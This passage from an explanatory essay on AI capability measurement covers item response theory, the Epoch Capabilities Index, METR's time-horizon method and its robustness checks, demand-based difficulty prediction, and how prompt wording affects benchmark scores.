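Another problem is that different parameter values can fit the same answers equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions together can determine its value. In item response theory, the chance of success depends on ability only through a(θ − b). If the evaluator adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty, no prediction changes. The predictions also stay the same if the evaluator doubles all the abilities and difficulties and halves all the discriminations. The answers therefore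 can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units.

The remedy is *anchoring*, which means fixing some values by convention, as the Celsius scale sets 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water. An evaluator might give one problem a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, then express everything else relative to it. Abilities from two separate tests are comparable only if the tests share problems or systems that link their scales.

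Anchoring can't supply information that the test lacks. If a system solves every problem, the evaluator can tell from the data that its ability is high but not how high, and the maximum-likelihood estimate has no finite value. In a DINA model where every problem needs both addition and subtraction, a system that lacks one skill can't be distinguished from a system that lacks both. The separate one-step problems in the evaluator's specification help because they test some of the sub-skills on their own.

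### Estimating items from a few dozen related systems

Developers of school tests can try out a question on thousands of students, but AI benchmarks often have results from only a few dozen systems or fewer. In Truong and Koyejo's collection of benchmark data, MMLU-Pro has answers from 48 systems to roughly 12,000 questions, and WebArena, which tests website use, has results from 14 systems on 812 tasks. Having many questions helps in estimating each system's capability but does little to help estimate the difficulty of each question. A model with a difficulty and a discrimination parameter for every WebArena task would have 1,624 item parameters, with only 14 results for estimating each pair.

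Results from 14 systems give only an imprecise estimate of a task's difficulty, even under favorable assumptions. Suppose the evaluator already knows every system's ability, all the discriminations are 1, and every ability equals the task's difficulty, which is where a result is most informative. The standard error of the difficulty is still about 0.53, and an error of that size would turn a 50% chance of success into about 37%. With 48 systems, the standard error falls to 0.29. Real conditions are worse, because the abilities are uncertain and many systems are far from the task's difficulty. Estimating a discrimination is harder still, because it takes results from systems at several levels of ability.

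Several of the 48 systems may also be versions of one product or have similar training data, so together they may provide much less evidence than 48 unrelated test takers. Truong and Koyejo point out that the "population" of AI models is arbitrary, because it consists of whichever models researchers choose to evaluate. A question's difficulty relative to the other questions might change when developers change their training methods.

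Evaluators can reduce the number of quantities to estimate, for example by assuming that all items have the same discrimination. They can also use a *hierarchical* model, which treats the difficulties within a benchmark as draws from a common distribution, so that the estimated difficulty of a poorly measured item moves towards the benchmark's average. If a theory predicts difficulty from the measured demands of a task, its predictions can also inform the estimates. All of these methods replace missing data with assumptions, so the evaluator needs some way to check those assumptions.

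### When a composite index is the right model

In item response theory, ability is assumed to be a common cause of the scores. If one ability causes success on several tests, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Removing a test makes the estimate of that ability less precise but shouldn't change which ability is being estimated.

A *composite index* has a different logic. Its parts define it, so they need not correlate. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

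I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where I is the index, each x is a score on one part and each w is its weight. Imagine an office whose work is 60% translation and 40% spreadsheets. One system scores 90 on translation and 50 on spreadsheets, and another scores 60 and 95. Both get an index of 74. (The numbers are invented.) They are equally useful to this office, if its weights are right, but nothing follows about a shared ability. If the office stops doing spreadsheets, the index has to change, because the question has changed.

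A composite is the right choice when someone needs a summary for a particular purpose and can defend the weights. A low correlation between translation and spreadsheet scores would not count against it. But a composite gives no grounds for predicting success on a third kind of work, while a well-supported latent variable might.

Truong and Koyejo also describe network models, in which skills directly affect one another without a common cause. These models can produce correlated scores too, so correlation alone doesn't prove that a single ability exists.

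### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that uses an item response equation to compare AI systems from different years. Researchers need such a method because a benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best systems, and old and new systems have often taken different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

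Their equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α (alpha) is its slope. This is the two-parameter equation from item response theory, except that each "item" is a whole benchmark and the result is an average score instead of a single right or wrong answer. Ho and colleagues chose averages because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. The choice also eases the shortage of systems, since there are only 76 benchmark parameters to estimate and each benchmark has about 35 scores on average.

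Ho and colleagues solved the same two identifiability problems, of the zero point and the units, by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 2.65. For the current index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

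Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a system at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a system at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems better near its own difficulty, while WeirdML separates them over a wider range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) reported a record index of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With the slopes in the table, a system at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and almost 100% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI would no longer separate it from stronger systems.

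The original method found the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of systems. The uncertainty can be large for older and weaker systems. In Epoch AI's table of results, a small 2023 model called StableLM has an index of 54 with a 90% interval from 33 to 72, whereas Claude Opus 5 has 162 with an interval from 159 to 165. The two anchor systems have no interval because their values are fixed by convention, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

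The probability distribution in the new model can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) shows in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this adjustment affects the results. Ho and colleagues had a related problem and think they probably overestimated the difficulty of very hard benchmarks. Few systems did well on these benchmarks, so most of the scores lay on the flat part of the curve.

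#### What a higher index means

A higher index means the equation predicts better scores across the benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ.

The Rasch model shows why the objection is correct. Suppose an evaluator replaces each ability θ with A = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with B = exp(b). The chance of success becomes A / (A + B), and every prediction stays the same. But equal gaps on the old scale are now equal ratios. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second step looks much larger than the first. Because both scales give the same predictions, the scores can't show which spacing is real. Comparisons such as "ten points in a year" are useful as long as everyone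 uses the same equation, but they don't establish that equal steps are equal amounts of capability.

One number may not be enough to describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the equation's predictions. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of about 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71). That is a good fit for such a simple equation, although the same scores helped to fit it. The errors differed between model families. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

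Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each system's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Systems can rank differently in one field than on the general index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

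#### Latent variable or composite?

Epoch AI describes the index in both ways. Its *Overview* calls the index a "composite metric" built from 41 benchmarks, while elsewhere Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test that captures a broad underlying capability. The equation belongs to a latent-variable model, and its good fit gives some support to the second description. But newer systems tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so the scores would correlate even if programming and vision were separate skills that developers happened to improve at the same time.

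The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks more than it would if it simply measured a common cause. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The original collection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

How much this distinction matters depends on the claim. Someone who says that Claude Fable 5.2 does better than earlier systems across Epoch AI's benchmarks can treat the index as a composite and needs only a defensible selection of benchmarks. The index has to be read as a measure of a latent capability if the claim is that the model is more capable in general, including at work unlike any of the benchmarks. Different systems have different specialised strengths, which is evidence against relying on one number for the broader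 claim.

### Choosing a model

A sensible rule is to use the simplest model that answers the question and has assumptions the evaluator can check. The table applies this rule to some common questions.

| Question | Simplest suitable model | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What share of problems like these will a system solve? | Classical test theory | The problems fairly represent the intended kind. |
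| How do systems compare if they took different sets of problems? | Rasch model | The sets share enough problems or systems, and the problems have similar discriminations. |
| How do they compare if some problems separate systems much more sharply? | Item response model with discriminations | There are enough varied systems to estimate each discrimination. |
| Which skills does a system lack? | Cognitive diagnostic model | The Q-matrix is right, and some problems isolate each skill. |
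| What does success at one skill show about another? | Bayesian network | Systems rarely have a later skill without its prerequisites. |
| How useful is a system for a known mix of work? | Composite index | The weights match the work. |

A more complex model may fit the data better simply because it has more parameters. If the evaluator has too few systems to check the extra assumptions, using the simpler model and making a narrower claim is safer. Evaluators can add terms for wording or computing budget to any of the first five models, but each added term needs its own data.

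For the invented evaluation, the evaluator starts with the Rasch model because the theory is about what makes problems hard, and the model places each problem's difficulty on the same scale as each system's ability. A system's ability equals a problem's difficulty when it solves the problem half the time, which is also the threshold in the specification. An average would be enough just to compare the systems, since they all attempt the same problems and the Rasch model will rank them in the same order. The evaluator will add discriminations only if some problems separate the systems much more sharply than others, and only after reading those problems to see why.

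## Can the theory say in advance which tasks will be hard?

The Rasch model estimates the difficulty of each word problem in the invented evaluation from the systems' answers. This estimate can forecast how the next system will do on the same problem, but it can't explain why systems fail, because it is based only on whether they failed. The model also can't estimate the difficulty of a new problem until some systems have tried it.

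A theory can fill this gap by deriving difficulty from features of the task. A *demand* is a feature that makes an item harder according to the theory, such as the number of steps. Instead of estimating a separate difficulty b for every problem, the evaluator uses a formula:

b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the level of one demand in the problem, and each w is how much difficulty one unit of that demand adds. For 100 problems, the evaluator must estimate 100 difficulties under the plain Rasch model but only two weights under a formula with two demands. The evaluator can therefore estimate the weights from some of the problems and use them to predict the difficulties of the rest.

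The formula also predicts the difficulty of new problems, so results can contradict it in a way they can't contradict fitted difficulties. If it predicts that a problem will be easy and nearly every system then fails, either the theory or the problem is faulty. Three research groups have built evaluations on this idea, differing mainly in where they get the demands.

### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden and colleagues (2023) ask what a single failure shows about a system. A program moving around a simulated room might fail to fetch a reward that has rolled behind a wall because it lacks *object permanence*, the understanding that hidden things still exist, or because it is bad at steering around walls. But if it usually fetches rewards that stay in view along the same route, bad steering becomes an unlikely explanation.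 Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference *triangulation*.

They carry it out with a *measurement layout*, a Bayesian network that connects the demands of each task to the capabilities of the system. Unlike a network of skills that a system has or lacks, a layout can give each capability and each demand a level. A simplified layout with two capabilities looks like this:

P = σ(c₁ − d₁) × σ(c₂ − d₂)

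Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve from item response theory. Each c is a capability level and each d is the matching demand. Multiplying the two parts means great skill at steering can't make up for a lack of object permanence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has a steering level of 3 and an object-permanence level of 0, and the route has a steering demand of 1. When the reward stays in view, only steering matters, and the program succeeds with probability σ(2), or 88%. When the reward is hidden, the task also has an object-permanence demand of 2, and the probability falls to 88% × 12%, or about 10%. An evaluator sees only the successes and failures and infers the capability levels from them.

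Because the demands are known, an evaluator can do this for a single system if it is tested on enough varied tasks, whereas item response models need results from many systems. Burden and colleagues applied layouts to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on tests from animal psychology, and to 30 simulated agents on a set of object-permanence tasks. The simulated agents are a useful check because their designer knows what each one can do.

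The method depends heavily on the person who draws the layout. If the real obstacle is the number of walls and the layout records only how long the reward is hidden, the calculation will attribute failures to the wrong capability, and may assign that conclusion a high probability. Demands are also easier to measure in a simulated room, where the designer sets every distance, than in a legal question, which has no distances to measure.

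### Demand scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to rate the demands of ordinary benchmark questions. They wrote 18 rubrics that describe in detail what a low or high demand looks like. GPT-4o reads each question alongside a rubric and rates the demand on a scale from 0 to 5. *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of these scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences, to choose smaller sets of test questions.

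The rating depends on the question and the rubric, so the evaluator can rate a question before any system attempts it. To use invented ratings, Ana's pencil problem might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for verbal comprehension and a 0 for natural science. Averaging the ratings over a whole benchmark also gives a rough check on whether its questions require the abilities its name suggests.

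Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on each scale by plotting its success rate against the demand level. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A question that needs little logic can still be hard because it needs a lot of chemistry, so they select the questions for each curve to limit the influence of the other demands. The results for all the scales form an *ability profile* in the same units as the demands. If a system's ability in quantitative reasoning is 3, it should usually fail questions that demand a 5.

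To predict success from the ratings, a separate statistical model called an *assessor* learns from a system's past results how the two are related. It then estimates the probability that the system will answer a new question correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 language models on 63 tasks. Assessors using the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the question's text, and the advantage was greatest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

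The result on unfamiliar tasks matters most for the theory. A method that predicts results from the text of questions can learn that a system does badly on questions that look like a particular chemistry exam, but this doesn't help once the exam changes. A demand for logical reasoning, by contrast, can turn up in any subject.

Good predictions support the scales as a set, but they don't show that each scale measures what its name suggests. For example, the critical thinking ratings might mostly track question length and still be useful to an assessor. The rater is also a language model, so its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for language models. This doesn't make the predictions worse, but it weakens the claim that the scales explain why tasks are difficult.

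### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, relies on one demand, the time that a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. The equation is

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where P is the probability that the AI completes the task, t is the human time, h is the AI's *time horizon* and β (beta) is a slope. When t equals h, P is 50%. Because the equation uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

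The same equation gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes. So an AI with a "12-hour horizon" may fail one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour.

The horizon describes task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

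Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the equation does not include release dates. The exponential trend is therefore a finding, not an assumption METR built into the method.

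#### How METR gets the human times

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's value.

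The people doing each task start without prior context, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

How long a task takes people predicts an AI model's success better across groups of tasks than on individual ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would succeed on roughly half its attempts at any task near its horizon, so something besides length affects which tasks it can do.

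*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives examples where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AIs. Some simple spatial or physical puzzles are quick for people but hard for AIs, and AIs can quickly do other work that would take people an extremely long time.

#### How far the horizon depends on the analysis

METR published its own checks in March 2026, refitting the data in many ways (METR, 2026). It focused mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

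| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task | Down 10–15% for recent models |
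| Adjusting for errors in the human times | Down 36% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but very uncertain |

The errors in the human times are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which raises the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

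In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures let the curve fall more steeply. At the edge of the task suite, part of the measured horizon therefore comes from METR's choice of a logistic curve.

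The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small group of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a few tasks simply have too much influence. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

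The trend is much steadier than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human data and found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that grows with task length would. METR could have introduced that kind of error if it gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

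#### Does difficulty rise evenly with the logarithm of time?

METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the logarithm with a flexible curve:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α (alpha) is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The shape of f is estimated from the data, with the constraint that f never falls as human time increases.

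The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is an example of the objection in *General capability* that measures of AI capability lack equal units.

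To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came mostly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from chance. The pooled evidence therefore counts against METR's exact assumption in that range, but not against the broader claim that longer tasks are harder. Today's leading systems have horizons far beyond that range. For them, the concern is that f could turn flat or steep again among tasks longer than any METR has tested.

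The equation is also silent about *why* long tasks are harder. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes a mechanism, in which an AI has the same chance of going wrong during every minute of human work. Success then halves over each fixed stretch of time:

P = 0.5^(t/h)

If the failure rate is constant over the length of a task, an AI that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. This is only weak evidence against a constant failure rate, because METR thinks its fitted curve makes 80% horizons look too short.

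#### Does it hold for real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The main objection to this reading is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained and mostly about software, and a program can score the results.

METR largely agrees. It reports that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between fields, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do someone's job for an eight-hour day.

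Outside software, the time humans take on a task is sometimes a poor guide even to its relative difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on video-understanding tasks, where human time had little correlation with AI success. They also cite a study that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Such results refute the theory in those fields, because a time horizon means little where longer tasks aren't reliably harder.

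*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes for Google.

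The gap is too large to ignore, but it isn't a direct test of METR's measurements. Naam's comparison estimates horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds another modelling step. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. That could matter a great deal, since an AI can never reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length have no solution. The safest reading is that human time helps predict success on tasks like METR's, but that a horizon measured on those tasks can be much longer than the horizon for ordinary work.

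#### The method in late 2026

METR keeps running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks expected to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks, generally for confusing descriptions, loopholes or scoring errors. By February, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

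*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

The new tasks also include some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design AI evaluations, METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an AI can finish a programming task that takes people a week but fails at a shorter task that needs judgement, then human time leaves out some other demand that makes tasks hard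 for AI. One candidate is how hard it is to check whether the work is good. METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't yet say how much this second demand matters.

According to Faisal, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. An estimate recorded before any AI attempts the task can still support a prediction, but the prediction then depends partly on someone's guess about the task. Measuring real times is expensive because, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, each new benchmark needs its own human study. *BRIDGE* instead predicts human times from the performance of AI models. That may be a good way to describe a benchmark in familiar units, but times derived from AI scores can't be used to predict those same scores in advance.

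### Predictions for the invented evaluation

The evaluator's theory of word problems is simpler than any of these, with the number of dependent steps as its only demand. Before the main test, the evaluator writes down a prediction for one system:

P = σ(0.8(6 − steps))

The 6 is the chain length at which the system should succeed half the time, and the 0.8 sets how quickly success falls. This is a Rasch model with an ability of 4.8 and a difficulty of 0.8 for each step. Each extra step cuts the odds of success by a little more than half. The formula predicts 83% success at four steps, 50% at six and 17% at eight. (All the numbers are invented.)

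With these figures, the evaluator is predicting more than that longer chains are harder. If the system had the same chance of failing at every step, as in the half-life theory, and also succeeded 50% of the time at six steps, it would succeed 63% of the time at four steps and 40% at eight.

The formula also predicts values for the other results in the specification. Supplying the first three answers in a five-step problem should raise the success rate from 69% to 96%. For a problem with eight calculations but no chain longer than four, the success rate should be near 83% if the system rarely makes mistakes in single calculations.

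The table compares the evaluator's plan with the three published approaches.

| Approach | Fixed before the scores | Fitted to the scores | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement layouts | The demands of each task and the way capabilities combine | Each system's capability levels | A system often fails new tasks whose demands are well below its estimated capabilities. |
| Demand scales | The rubrics, and a rating of each question that uses no scores | Ability profiles and the assessor | On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings predict success no better than a system's average score does. |
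| METR's time horizon | The human times and the logistic curve, apart from later corrections to tasks | A horizon and a slope for each system | Among new tasks of the same kind, success doesn't fall as human time rises. |
| Invented word problems | The steps in each problem, the 6 and the 0.8 | Nothing, for this first prediction | Success is far from 83%, 50% and 17% at four, six and eight steps. |

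Even a perfect match with the predicted percentages would leave a rival theory standing. Each step in a word problem takes words to describe, so problems with more steps are also longer. Perhaps the system copes well with chains of calculations and simply loses track of long texts. If every step takes k words, the rival theory can use the formula

P = σ(0.8(6 − words/k))

and it will predict exactly the same 83%, 50% and 17%. The specification calls for short sentences and everyday words, which keeps each sentence easy but doesn't stop the whole text from growing with the chain. To tell the two theories apart, the evaluator will need problems in which the number of steps and the length of the text vary separately.

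## How should prompts, tools and computing budget be handled?

The evaluator's predictions for the word problems are still incomplete. The same system may score differently if someone rewords the problems, lets it reason for longer or gives it a second attempt, so the evaluator has to decide how to handle each of these conditions before the test.

### Why the errors don't cancel

Classical test theory assumes that errors are random and cancel out over a long test. Jo and Wilson find this fairly reasonable for people but not for AI systems, whose answers can shift in a consistent direction with the wording, settings and context.

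In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. When Jiang and Zhai described the same orders with "left" and "right", its accuracy fell to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Asking more questions in the left-right wording would measure this bias more precisely but would not reduce it.

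Jo and Wilson add such effects, called *systematic variation*, to the equation of classical test theory:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ (phi) is the observed score on question i, θᵢ is the system's underlying score on that question, and εᵢ (epsilon) is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording x, the sampling settings h and the context c. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Context includes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the question. The dots stand for any other condition that matters, such as tools.

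The equation simplifies by adding the effects as if they were separate, but they can interact. For example, wording may matter less when a system reasons for longer.

### Why one phrasing isn't enough

Jo and Wilson describe writing a benchmark question as two draws. The benchmark's curator first picks a question from all those that belong to the subject, then picks one phrasing from all the natural ways of asking it. Curators usually include many questions but only one phrasing of each.

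Suppose a system solves a problem on 70% of its attempts. Its underlying score might be 70%, if the wording makes no difference, or 80%, if the wording lowers the result by 10 points. The result depends only on the sum of θᵢ and s(xᵢ), so repeating the problem in the same words can't distinguish these cases, and the underlying score isn't identifiable.

Averaging over many questions may not cancel out the effects of wording. The gains and losses would tend to cancel if the effects were independent, but the same people or software usually write a whole benchmark, so the phrasings share a style and may shift scores in the same direction.

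Jo and Wilson therefore need a further assumption, that wording effects average zero over the natural phrasings of each question:

E[s(x)] = 0

E denotes the average over those phrasings. The assumption is partly a definition, since it makes θᵢ the system's average score over natural phrasings. The evaluator's main decision is which phrasings count as natural.

Once that is settled, the evaluator can write many versions of a question and average the scores. Each version is a *perturbation*, a change to an item that should not change the capability the item requires. As the number of versions grows, their average approaches θᵢ if they are independent draws from the natural phrasings, or θᵢ + δᵢ if they come from another source, where δᵢ (delta) is the average wording effect in that source. In the invented example, if a language model writes every version in a stiff style that lowers the system's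 score by 4 points, averaging a thousand versions will still give 76% instead of 80%.

Jo and Wilson argue that this bias shrinks as the generated phrasings get closer to the natural ones. Strictly, closeness only limits how large the bias can be, and closeness is hard to check because nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes its paraphrases from an unrepresentative source, a model trained to find wordings that make other models fail. Among questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single such paraphrase led to errors on between 4.5% and 9.9%, depending on the benchmark and the version of the paraphrasing model. These figures are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often ordinary users will see an error.

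### How large are wording effects?

Jo and Wilson measured how wording affected the scores of seven small open models on eight tasks, using 20 rewordings of each question. Average scores on the original and reworded benchmarks differed by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on the model. On a rhyming task, one Llama model did worse with the original wording than with the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model did better. On individual questions, scores typically varied by 10 to 50 points. Some of that variation probably came from random sampling, since the models ran at a high temperature.

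In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. All of these models are now old, so the experiments show that the problem exists but not how serious it is today.

Scoring methods have also exaggerated prompt sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. But some sensitivity was real. When people graded a sample of answers from six benchmarks, 27% of the questions received correct answers under some templates and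 wrong ones under others.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, also find that averages stay steady across different wordings while individual answers change. They tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. Most were small or fairly old, but they included GPT-5.4 mini. The models ranked in almost the same order on the original wording as on the average over several wordings. Yet the median model answered about 20% of GSM8K's word problems, and 37% of MMLU's questions, correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. In a further test of four models, two different wordings gave conflicting results more often than two attempts at one wording did in 11 of 12 comparisons, so randomness can't explain the whole effect.

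*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look much worse, but it applies a very strict standard. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% of them in every wording tried. Across the benchmarks, each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A system with a steady 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time, so the result is compatible with rewording having a small average effect.

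For some instructions, though, wording greatly changes even the averages. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for answers of an exact length. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.5% of the time when told to answer "using exactly" a given number of words, but 28.9% of the time when told to avoid any other word count. Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth under another equivalent wording. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning in these tests, which may have made it more sensitive to wording.

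Rewording a prompt does not always have a detectable effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models chose whether to help a living being or an object first, and 262 carefully checked rewordings produced no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

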